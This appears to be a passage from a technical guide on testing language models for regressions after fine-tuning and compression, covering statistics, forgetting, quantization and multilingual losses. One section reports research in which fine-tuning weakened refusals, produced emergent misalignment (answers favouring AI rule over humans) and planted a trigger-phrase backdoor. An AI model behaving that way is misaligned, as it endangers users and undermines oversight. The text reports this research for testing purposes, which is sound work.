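A developer who tests 20 equally good variants at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Any adjusted value that falls below the one before it is raised to match. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, applied the method to the published MMLU scores of nine models, which gave 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including a gap of 1.3 points on 14,042 questions. Only total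 scores were available, so Chandrahas had to treat them as independent. An item-by-item test might have confirmed more of the gaps.

In regression testing, missing a real drop is often more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Suppose five variants are all truly 2 points worse. On 1,000 items with 10% flips, each has a 36% chance of passing the McNemar test. If their results were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one passed, and the developer would release a variant that passed. Holm's correction makes this worse because it requires stronger evidence before flagging any variant. The correction helps in a non-inferiority test, where a variant needs a low p-value to pass. The risk of choosing a variant that passed by chance is another reason to test the chosen variant on items held out until the end.

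Remaking a variant by the same method can also change the test result. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples of calibration text from the same source. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. A passed test therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, and a newly quantized copy needs its own test.

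Checking the results too often causes a similar problem. A developer might run 500 items, check the p-value, and keep adding 500 more until the result is conclusive. Each check gives noise another chance to cross the threshold. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves this for systems that keep generating and checking answers until one seems good enough to release, and compares it to "p-hacking". The paper uses measures of evidence that stay valid no matter when the checking stops. A developer who prefers an ordinary test can fix the number of items in advance and check the p-value only once, after running them all.

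### Can a battery leave out items that rarely flip?

Only flips enter the McNemar test, so running an item that never flips wastes money. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing such items when many variants need testing. To find them, they ran the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3. The model answered 5,604 of the 12,032 questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Removing these left just over half the questions but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

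Removing items on which both models agree saves computation but does not make the test more sensitive. It also makes the same drop a larger percentage of the items that remain, so a 2-point limit or margin set for the full benchmark no longer applies.

The greater risk is that the selection depends on how the original model behaves under a little random noise. Ordinary rounding resembles such noise, but a faulty conversion can also change confident answers, and fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse a question it used to answer correctly every time. The discarded questions include those the original model answered most reliably, and a new failure on one of them would be the clearest sign of damage.

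*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a small selection of items, on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on new models resembling those used to develop the method, and they did much worse on stronger models. The study concerns predicting scores rather than detecting losses, but selecting items based on past flips also relies on new models resembling earlier ones.

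A developer can add back a random sample of the discarded items and still avoid running most of them. If a new failure affects 1% of the discarded items, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one case. One wrong answer from the variant would not be statistically significant, but it is worth reading if the original model answered the same question correctly in all ten runs.

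## What have these tests found after fine-tuning?

Many fine-tuned models have lost much of what the original models could do. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared 19 fine-tuned models with their reference models. Sixteen are popular downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, eight specializing in mathematics and eight in programming. The researchers trained the other three to estimate a meal's nutrients from its description. The table shows some of the average scores.

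| Models | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| | MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 90.6% | 50.2% |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| | CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |
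| | Recognizing a non-food query | 98.8% | 22.6% |

Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points across 11 equally weighted measures. The two nutrition measures fell by about 75 points each, and the other nine fell by 23.7 points on average. The worst of the three nutrition models was the Qwen3-8B model whose recognition of non-food queries dropped from 99.6% to 10.7%. Individual downloaded models could have similarly large drops. One 14-billion-parameter programming model lost 73.4 points on CoQA.

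These numbers describe popular models that people download. They don't show that fine-tuning has to cause losses this large, because the developers were presumably trying to raise mathematics and programming scores and had little reason to protect other abilities.

### Similar gains, very different losses

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) asked how much of this forgetting comes from the training settings. They repeated a published experiment that trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose the right software tool for a request. One setting used a high learning rate and a batch size of 64, meaning the model learns from 64 examples in each step. The other used a fifth of that learning rate and a batch size of 16. They ran each setting three times and averaged the results.

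| Test | Original | High rate, large batch | Low rate, small batch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use (the new task) | 41.2% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
| IFEval | 73.3% | 40.1% | 69.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.9% | 36.1% | 45.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 71.0% | 73.3% | 71.8% |

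The two variants differ by 1.03 points on the new task, tool use, and by 9.27 points in their average score on the six older tasks. The tool-use test has only 97 items, so 1.03 points is one question. A developer who picked the variant with the higher tool-use score would have chosen the one that scored 30 points lower on instruction following.

A second group's results show the same contrast when only the learning rate changes. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), two runs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 22.1% and 21.3% on AIME 2024. The first run used a learning rate four times higher and lowered the IFEval score from 73.9% to 54.4%. The second lowered it only to 68.9%.

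The table also shows which kinds of test detect the damage. MMLU changed by barely a point in the bad run. When Joshi and colleagues trained at their highest learning rate on three tasks, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write an answer, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model only with MMLU is therefore using one of the least sensitive tests available.

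### A rule for choosing the variant

If the highest score on the new task is a bad guide, developers need another rule. Joshi and colleagues propose adding the gain and the loss:

$$U=\Delta_{\text{new}}+\Delta_{\text{prior}}$$

$U$ is the sum of $\Delta_{\text{new}}$, the change in accuracy on the new task, and $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$, the average change over nine older abilities, which is usually negative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Where the test was large enough to split, they computed $U$ on one set of items and reported the selected version's scores on another. On a set of chemistry questions, the version with the best new-task score gained 36.8 points on the new task and lost an average of 8.5 on the older abilities, so its $U$ was 28.3. The version with the best $U$ gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, so its $U$ was 33.2.

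One weakness of the rule is that an extra point on the new task makes up for a nine-point loss in any single ability, because $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ averages nine of them. After training on questions from the American bar exam, the version with the best $U$ gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost an average of 9.9 points across the nine abilities. IFEval fell from 73.3% to 50.4%, and MATH, a test of competition-style mathematics, fell from 72.3% to 52.9%. Those losses may be acceptable for a tool that only answers legal questions. A developer with other users could set a limit for each ability, or use the paper's second rule, which selects the largest gain within a fixed average loss. With that limit set at 2 points, supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points on the bar exam.

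Running nine tests on 21 versions of a model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for a smaller set of tests. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 selected the same version as the full suite on the chemistry task, both for supervised fine-tuning and for a second training method. The researchers then tried one of these 23 on the tool-use and bar exam tasks. It consisted of MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which checks how a model handles harmful requests, and it chose the same versions as the full suite every time. Eleven of the other 22 sets did too, and the remaining 11 led to choices at most 1.4 points lower in $U$.

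Three tests are enough here because most abilities declined together as the learning rate rose. The CapTrack study found only weak correlations between losses in different abilities, probably because its variants came from different model families and training methods, whereas Joshi and colleagues trained one model on the same data at different learning rates. Developers can therefore use the small subset to rank training runs, but not to find out what the chosen model has lost. The subset doesn't include IFEval, where the score fell furthest in the tool-use example.

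Developers can also save money by training fewer versions. The paper describes a search that starts with the smallest batch and lowers the learning rate whenever the average loss exceeds 2 points. It needed four runs instead of 21, matched the best result on two tasks and missed it by 2.72 points on the bar exam. The researchers couldn't find a warning sign in the training itself, since neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss separated the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

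### Does on-policy training prevent forgetting?

Other researchers blame the source of the training text. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses written by a person or another model. In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it has just generated. This mostly shifts probability among responses the model was already fairly likely to produce, so it should change the model less than off-policy training does.

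In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning under different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved at mathematics, chemistry and tool use while its scores on older tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only with more forgetting, most severely in mathematics. The KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small image experiment. In the image experiment, they could calculate which correct labels would minimize this divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Their evidence suggests that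 staying close to the original model limits forgetting, and that on-policy training is one way to stay close.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the model gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost 38.5 on other tasks. With the reinforcement learning method GRPO, it gained 14.6 and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases, so they attributed the result to on-policy data, meaning outputs the model generates itself during training. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

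Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many developers have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for these developers. A copy of the model is given an expert's answer in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The student gets only the question, writes its own response, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that response. Models trained with SDFT learned new skills with little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning caused a lot. But for every method compared with SDFT, the paper reports the version that scored best on the new task, which can hide a version that scored nearly as well and forgot much less.

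Joshi and colleagues reran several of these comparisons, adding supervised runs with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch.

| Model and new task | Method | Change on new task | Average change on older tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | Supervised, high rate | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| | Supervised, low rate | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| | GRPO | +11.95 | −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | Supervised, high rate | +22.56 | −25.92 |
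| | Supervised, low rate | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| | GRPO | +21.39 | −1.97 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | Supervised, high rate | +4.32 | −24.00 |
| | Supervised, low rate | +6.23 | −2.72 |
| | GRPO | +8.65 | −0.09 |

In the first case, the difference between the methods disappears entirely. In the other two, most of the forgetting disappears, but GRPO keeps an advantage. SDFT also stayed ahead on the bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT worked across a wider range of learning rates as well. However, choosing the SDFT version with the best bar exam score gained 0.1 points on the exam and lost 3.1 points elsewhere.

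These comparisons change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student and varied only whether the teacher or the student wrote the training responses. At the lower of two learning rates, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate it dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the responses. In tests on an arithmetic game at more closely spaced learning rates, off-policy training, where the teacher writes the responses, caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every pair of runs. These results come from distillation, where the student sees the teacher's full probabilities, and may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

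Training on on-policy data doesn't always prevent regressions either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. With a form of on-policy self-distillation, its tool-use score fell from 48.90% before training to 9.93% at the end. In a version where the teacher followed the student more quickly, performance collapsed to near zero after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO, which is also on-policy, ended with higher scores than the original in every category.

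So on-policy training is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping old abilities, and the learning rate matters at least as much. Some evidence still favours on-policy training, however. *RL's Razor* compared the best trade-offs from many settings, so the criticism about badly chosen settings doesn't refute it, and nobody in this dispute has rerun its mathematics task, where the gap was widest. There is also a theoretical argument in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), which models reasoning as paths through a graph. It proves that supervised training drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation can keep them. A third remedy, mixing some of the original training text back in, works regardless of where the responses come from. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that this greatly reduces forgetting, though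 the result still depends on how the model is optimized.

Using a particular training method doesn't justify shortening the regression battery. Measuring the KL divergence on the new task takes little compute and is worth doing, but its link with forgetting didn't always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If the battery shows broad losses after supervised fine-tuning, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size are the easiest changes to try first.

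### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training examples are mathematics problems. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained three models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. The largest Qwen model improved from 77.8% to 95.1% on a mathematics test and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, which wasn't part of the fine-tuning. All three models also became substantially more likely to comply with a test set of harmful requests.

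The reasoning text seems to be responsible for the drop in safety. When the researchers trained on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning, safety fell much less. Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they tended to open with a warning, offer a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A simple text search found such justifications in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. These are rates of justification, not of harmful answers, but the two rose almost together during training with the reasoning (a correlation of 0.979). Ren and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including refusals.

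Their models were base models, which lack the instruction training that a chat assistant gets, but models with that training are vulnerable too. In the bar exam experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the version with the best $U$ scored 65.2% on WildGuardTest, down from 77.2%. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests, the score halved from an already poor 21.5% to 10.7%. After chemistry training, the scores fell less, to 75.1% and 18.0%. Both tests compare a judge model's verdict with labels in the dataset, so the totals don't show how many of the new failures are dangerous answers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning low-rank adapters on GSM8K's harmless mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful training data did.

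A test battery therefore needs refusal tests even when the fine-tuning data contain nothing objectionable. It also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a variant that refused everything would pass a test made only of harmful requests.

### When narrow training changes unrelated answers

A standard safety test detects weaker refusals, but most test batteries would have missed the change that Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. Then they asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended dangerous acts or declared that AI should rule over humans. On eight questions chosen to display the effect, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while the original model gave none. On a wider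 set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code didn't harm the model's other answers. The harm seems to come from examples that show an assistant deceiving its user, not from the insecure code alone. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

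The usual benchmarks would probably have given a developer little warning. HumanEval tests whether generated code works, and insecure code often does. MMLU is multiple choice, so the model never gets to say what it would do with unlimited power. A refusal test would have looked fairly reassuring, since the variant still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them. The TruthfulQA score did fall, but a developer would probably have read that as a problem with facts. It also fell by 12 points in the tool-use run described above, where nobody reported sinister behavior.

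A tester can reveal the change simply by asking open questions, sampling several answers to each and reading them. If 6% of answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, the tester needs about 50 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But no number of samples helps if the battery lacks the right input. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers almost only when the prompt contained that phrase.

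### Is a lost score a lost ability?

The mathematics models at the start of this section improved fivefold on competition problems, but their scores on school problems in ten languages fell from 90.6% to 50.2%. They can probably still do the arithmetic. The study calls its measure for the school problems "answer-prefix accuracy", which suggests that a correct answer in the wrong form counts as an error. A model that has learned one way of presenting solutions in English could lose many points for this reason.

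Fine-tuning can also lower a score by removing a useful habit. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on the medical questions themselves dropped from 31.2% to 23.5%. The model had learned to reason less before answering, and this probably caused the drop, rather than a loss of medical knowledge.

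Researchers have tried several ways to test whether an ability is still there after fine-tuning, and the easiest is to change the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, cited by Chen and colleagues, propose that a fine-tuned model often misidentifies the task and applies the new behaviour when the old one is needed. The nutrition model that answered a greeting with a carbohydrate estimate fits this description. If they are right, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should restore the old behaviour, and translating the request into another language sometimes restored it in their experiments.

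Results from added context are harder to interpret. The remedy in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* is to show the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model and let the original write the final reply. This kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses. The method is useful for anyone who can run two models, but the results don't show what the fine-tuned model retains, because the original model supplies the missing ability.

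In a control experiment, the researchers gave the fine-tuned nutrition models their own first answer as context and let them try again. Recognition of non-food queries fell from 22.6% to 17.9%, and replies in the right language fell from 1.9% to 1.3%. The models seem to have lost these abilities, or at least a second attempt can't restore them. However, the instructions also told the model to treat the first answer as helpful unless it contained concrete errors, which biases a model toward repeating its mistake. A plain question such as "Is this message about food?" would have been a fairer test.

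Brief retraining can restore much of a model's earlier behaviour. Chen and colleagues mention two studies in which forgotten behaviour returned after a little more training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers (2025) largely reversed the misalignment described above with a few hundred harmless examples. Shenfeld and colleagues retrained a fine-tuned model to match the original on general prompts, but this brought back only part of what it had lost. Quick recovery suggests that the ability was still in the weights, but the retraining may instead have taught it again. Telling these apart would require giving the same few examples to a similar model that never had the ability and seeing whether it learns as fast.

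Ren and colleagues found that many scores first fall and then recover with more of the same training. Their largest Qwen model scored 64.2% on IFEval before the mathematics training, 59.8% after a run with one pass through the data, and 68.9% after a run with the same number of steps but larger batches and eight passes. A developer who tested only one of these runs would have reported either a regression or an improvement, depending on the run. Recovery isn't guaranteed, though. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed little or no recovery, and neither did the largest model when it trained on short human-written solutions of mixed quality, which left its IFEval score at 52.8%. In the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, a third pass through the data hardly changed the older scores.

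The right repair depends on why the score fell. A developer can rerun the failed items with an explicit instruction, then with two worked examples, and read some of the answers to see whether the grader rejected them only for their form. If the model then answers correctly, changing the system prompt may be enough, although the developer has to rerun the whole battery with the new prompt. If it still fails, it is usually better to return to the original weights and train more gently.

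The same experiments are a warning for anyone who wants to remove an ability from a model, such as giving detailed help with a weapon. A low score may only mean that the test used the wrong prompt, and someone else could restore the ability with a little retraining.

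## What have these tests found after compression?

Some compressed models don't work at all. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 model files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running language models on a personal computer. The test covered every suitable file of up to 8 gigabytes in 15 model families that can follow instructions and write code. Six files solved none of the 164 programming problems, and a seventh solved at most six.

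The broken files loaded without errors and produced text at the usual speed. When Patodiya asked for a function that returns the length of a string, a 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B replied with unrelated words such as "Audi" and "sports". A 3-bit version wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what the function does, but left out the rest of the code.

### How the screen worked

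To avoid running all 164 problems on every file, Patodiya began with 15, chosen from 39 that 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had all solved. A working file should therefore pass most of them. Patodiya flagged a file if it solved at most two while high-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. The screen took about 30 seconds per file and flagged seven files, all of which then failed on the full set. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. The library had 48 files of that kind, so about one in seven was broken.

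Five of the seven files failed because of the recipe used to quantize them. Patodiya took the original weights behind these five and quantized them again without calibration, as the library's metadata suggested, and the results matched the library's files exactly. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya had attributed the failures to faulty conversion because another distributor's files for the Qwen and Phi models worked, but that distributor had used calibration text. Patodiya did not rebuild the other two files, both versions of Llama 3.2 1B, so the cause of their failure is unknown.

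The table shows how many of the 164 problems Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved with and without calibration.

| Format | No calibration | With calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 0 | 106–113 |
| 3-bit, small (Q3_K_S) | 0 | 13–30 |
| 3-bit, medium (Q3_K_M) | 0 | 76–89 |
| 3-bit, large (Q3_K_L) | 0 | 80–86 |

The library's 4-bit file solves 132. Oddly, the calibrated 2-bit version does better than the calibrated 3-bit ones, and Patodiya has no explanation. The same uncalibrated recipe also leaves the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model working. A developer can't tell from the recipe or the number of bits whether a file works without running it.

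The screen detects collapse but misses milder damage. The 2-bit file of the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of the 15 problems but only 10 of 49 others, compared with 28 for a 4-bit file of the same model. The screen also missed all 12 files of deepseek-coder-1.3B, which solved between one and six of the 15. Even the unquantized file did this badly, so the compressed files were no worse than their reference.

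Patodiya checked 66 files that had passed and found none broken. The random part of that sample is still statistically consistent with up to 22 broken files among the 223 it represents. All the tests were in Python, so a file that passed could still be useless in Korean.

### Would a cheaper check have caught them?

Running model-written code takes some care, so a library might prefer a check that uses only the text. Patodiya measured how often answers hit the length limit and how repetitive they were. A simple rule based on these two numbers flagged four of the seven broken files and six others, four of which were nearly useless too. It missed the other three broken files, whose answers were short and fluent.

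Perplexity did better. It was 27 to 5,700 times as high as in the original models for the five rebuilt files, but only about 5% higher for the 4-bit files. Any limit between 10 and 25 times the original would have caught all five. But Patodiya chose that range after seeing the results and did not measure most of the working files, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise. One calibrated 3-bit version had six times the original perplexity and still solved 76 problems. Perplexity and KL divergence are good at detecting badly damaged models but, as explained earlier, are little help in choosing the best of several near-original versions.

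The library still offered the five files, unchanged, in October 2026, two months after the test. People can also build files that behave differently once quantized, which is another reason to test the exact file that users will run.

### Knowledge survives better than reasoning

Most compressed models still work, but the damage is uneven. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared quantization, pruning and distillation on more than 40 datasets. The table gives some of the accuracies on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

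| Model and change | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, original | 61.4% | 76.8% | 30.2% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 61.2% | 73.3% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 61.4% | 71.6% | 19.8% |
| Half the weights pruned, SparseGPT | 48.3% | 36.9% | 8.4% |
| Half the weights pruned, Wanda | 40.6% | 19.5% | 7.6% |
| Half the layers removed, then distilled | 60.9% | 30.0% | 5.6% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B**, original | 71.8% | 86.7% | 75.6% |
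| 4-bit, GPTQ | 70.8% | 86.6% | 72.6% |
| Half the weights pruned, SparseGPT | 66.7% | 74.9% | 43.2% |

A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed large losses in two compressed models. With GPTQ, the Llama model's MMLU score stayed the same, but its MATH-500 score fell by a third. The distilled model lost half a point on MMLU and more than half of its ability to solve school problems.

Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over a long written solution, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one decision. They also note that researchers have long judged compression methods by MMLU and similar tests, so the methods still in use are those that do well on them. Both explanations are plausible, and the results don't distinguish between them. The Qwen model lost much less than Llama under the same 4-bit methods, so one model's result is a poor predictor of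 another's.

Smaller models show a similar pattern with more exceptions. Rahimov (2026) quantized seven models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to 4 bits in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*. Scores on school mathematics in several languages fell by 12% to 23% of their original value in the five models that could do it at all, and common-sense scores fell by 2% to 5%. Changes in programming scores ranged from a 6% gain to a 57% loss. Each result comes from a single run, and the programming test has only 164 problems, so the individual numbers are rough. The order of abilities from most to least affected was only weakly consistent across models.

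Difficulty alone doesn't explain which tests lose the most. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B lost 16.5 points on HellaSwag, an easy common-sense test, and 5.2 on the harder MMLU.

Neither Lee and colleagues' 13 datasets nor Rahimov's six benchmarks cover long inputs or tool use, although many products now depend on both. Tool use deserves particular care because an agent may make many calls in a row. If errors are independent, a model that gets each call right 99% of the time completes 20 calls without an error 82% of the time. If compression lowers the rate per call to 97%, the model completes all 20 correctly 54% of the time, but a test of single calls would show a drop of two points. CapTrack's tests of tool calls and long documents, with some longer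 tasks added, would be a reasonable way to start testing both.

### Small models, large models and 8-bit formats

Quantizing to 4 bits lowers small models' scores the most. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the GSM8K score of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 33.4% to 18.0% with AWQ and to 8.0% with GPTQ. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.7% before quantization and slightly higher after either method. Von Rad and colleagues also found that quantized reasoning models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters could lose up to 30% of their GSM8K score. One likely reason is that larger models have more redundancy, so errors in individual weights matter less.

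Losses from 8-bit compression are usually small. Lee and colleagues tested FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, on five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Changes in average scores on two groups of benchmarks ranged from −1.3 to +0.3 points. Red Hat reported in 2024 that its 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 kept 99.9% of the original models' programming accuracy and its 4-bit versions kept 98.9%. Red Hat publishes compressed models and so has an interest in good results, but it tuned its settings on one set of benchmarks and checked them on others.

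Results vary between 8-bit methods, however, and some are terrible. SmoothQuant, which also rounds the intermediate results, cut the 405-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score from 60.0 to 18.2. Two 4-bit versions of the same model scored about 59, so having fewer bits can't fully explain the drop. A fault in the conversion or the software seems more likely, as with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose 39-point drop came partly from its serving software. Another 8-bit method cut a 70-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 16.5 to 2.8, while its school mathematics score barely changed.

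For FP8, a developer can reasonably expect to find little. They still need to run the battery, mainly to catch a bad conversion.

### Languages other than English

Many developers calibrate on English text only. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, measured how this affects other languages by compressing two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits, with 128 samples of English web text for calibration. The table shows the factor by which perplexity rose.

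| Language | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

On a multilingual version of MMLU, the compressed Qwen model lost 21 to 23 points of accuracy in each of three languages, but it lost a larger share of its lead over guessing in Japanese and Korean than in English. Its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English, from 52.1% to 30.7% in Japanese and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. Because the questions have four options, guessing alone scores 25%. The model therefore kept 42% of its lead over guessing in English, 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean, where its accuracy was close to chance.

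These are small models at a very low precision. However, *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) found that even at 4 bits, some languages collapsed in recent Gemma and Qwen models, to the point where the model gave no valid answer. The affected languages had little training data or used certain non-Latin scripts, and they differed between the two families. By contrast, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no extra harm to other languages in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model calibrated on English. Model size probably explains much of the disagreement.

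Automatic tests may also miss damage that readers notice. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared Cohere's 103-billion-parameter Command R+ with a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version's average score on automatic tests was 1.7% lower in Japanese and 0.3% lower in French. When people fluent in each language judged which model's answer to the same prompt was better, the declines were 16.0% in Japanese and 16.6% in French.

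The human ratings and the automatic scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers encouraged raters to avoid ties, so an answer that was only slightly worse counted as a full loss, and some of the prompts were deliberately harder than those in public benchmarks. But the raters could tell the models apart in French, where the automatic tests had found almost no difference. This also casts doubt on the idea that compression is safe for languages in the Latin alphabet. A developer with many French users should have some of them read the model's answers.

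### What the calibration text changes

If English calibration harms Arabic, a model might do best on the text used to calibrate it. An older benchmark, *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024), tested this by calibrating a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset at a time, then evaluating it on that dataset and on three others for the same task. This allowed a comparison of matched and out-of-distribution data with the same model and method.

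Calibrating a compressed model on the same dataset used to test it often didn't help. A model reduced to 3 bits with GPTQ was tested without worked examples on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. It scored 45.3 after calibration on SQuAD and 48.9 to 50.8 after calibration on one of three other question sets. The choice of calibration text could still matter a lot. A 4-bit version scored 70.8 at judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews after calibration on those reviews, but 17.9 after calibration on another sentiment dataset. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores rose to 83.7 and 56.7 and the gap narrowed, which suggests that part of the loss came from the model not knowing what form of answer to give.

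*Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared single-language and mixed calibration text on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that a multilingual mixture gave the lowest perplexity. In the 70-billion-parameter study, calibrating on other languages brought no significant benefit, perhaps because there was little damage to prevent. In Patodiya's files, using calibration text raised the 2-bit Qwen model from zero to more than 100 solved problems, while using Python code instead of Wikipedia text added only 6 to 13 more at each level.

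Thomas tried to repair the damage from compression by training a tiny adapter for each language. The adapters reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. But across all eight non-English languages, they recovered only 28% of the lost accuracy for Qwen and 17% for Llama. An improvement in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the model has been repaired.

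The choice of text matters more for pruned models than for quantized ones. Von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with mathematics and science questions, and a pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%. However, the new text included GSM8K problems, so GSM8K was no longer an out-of-distribution test. The same text did not significantly help quantized models, probably because quantization keeps an approximation of every weight while pruning discards half of them.

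### Pruning and removing experts

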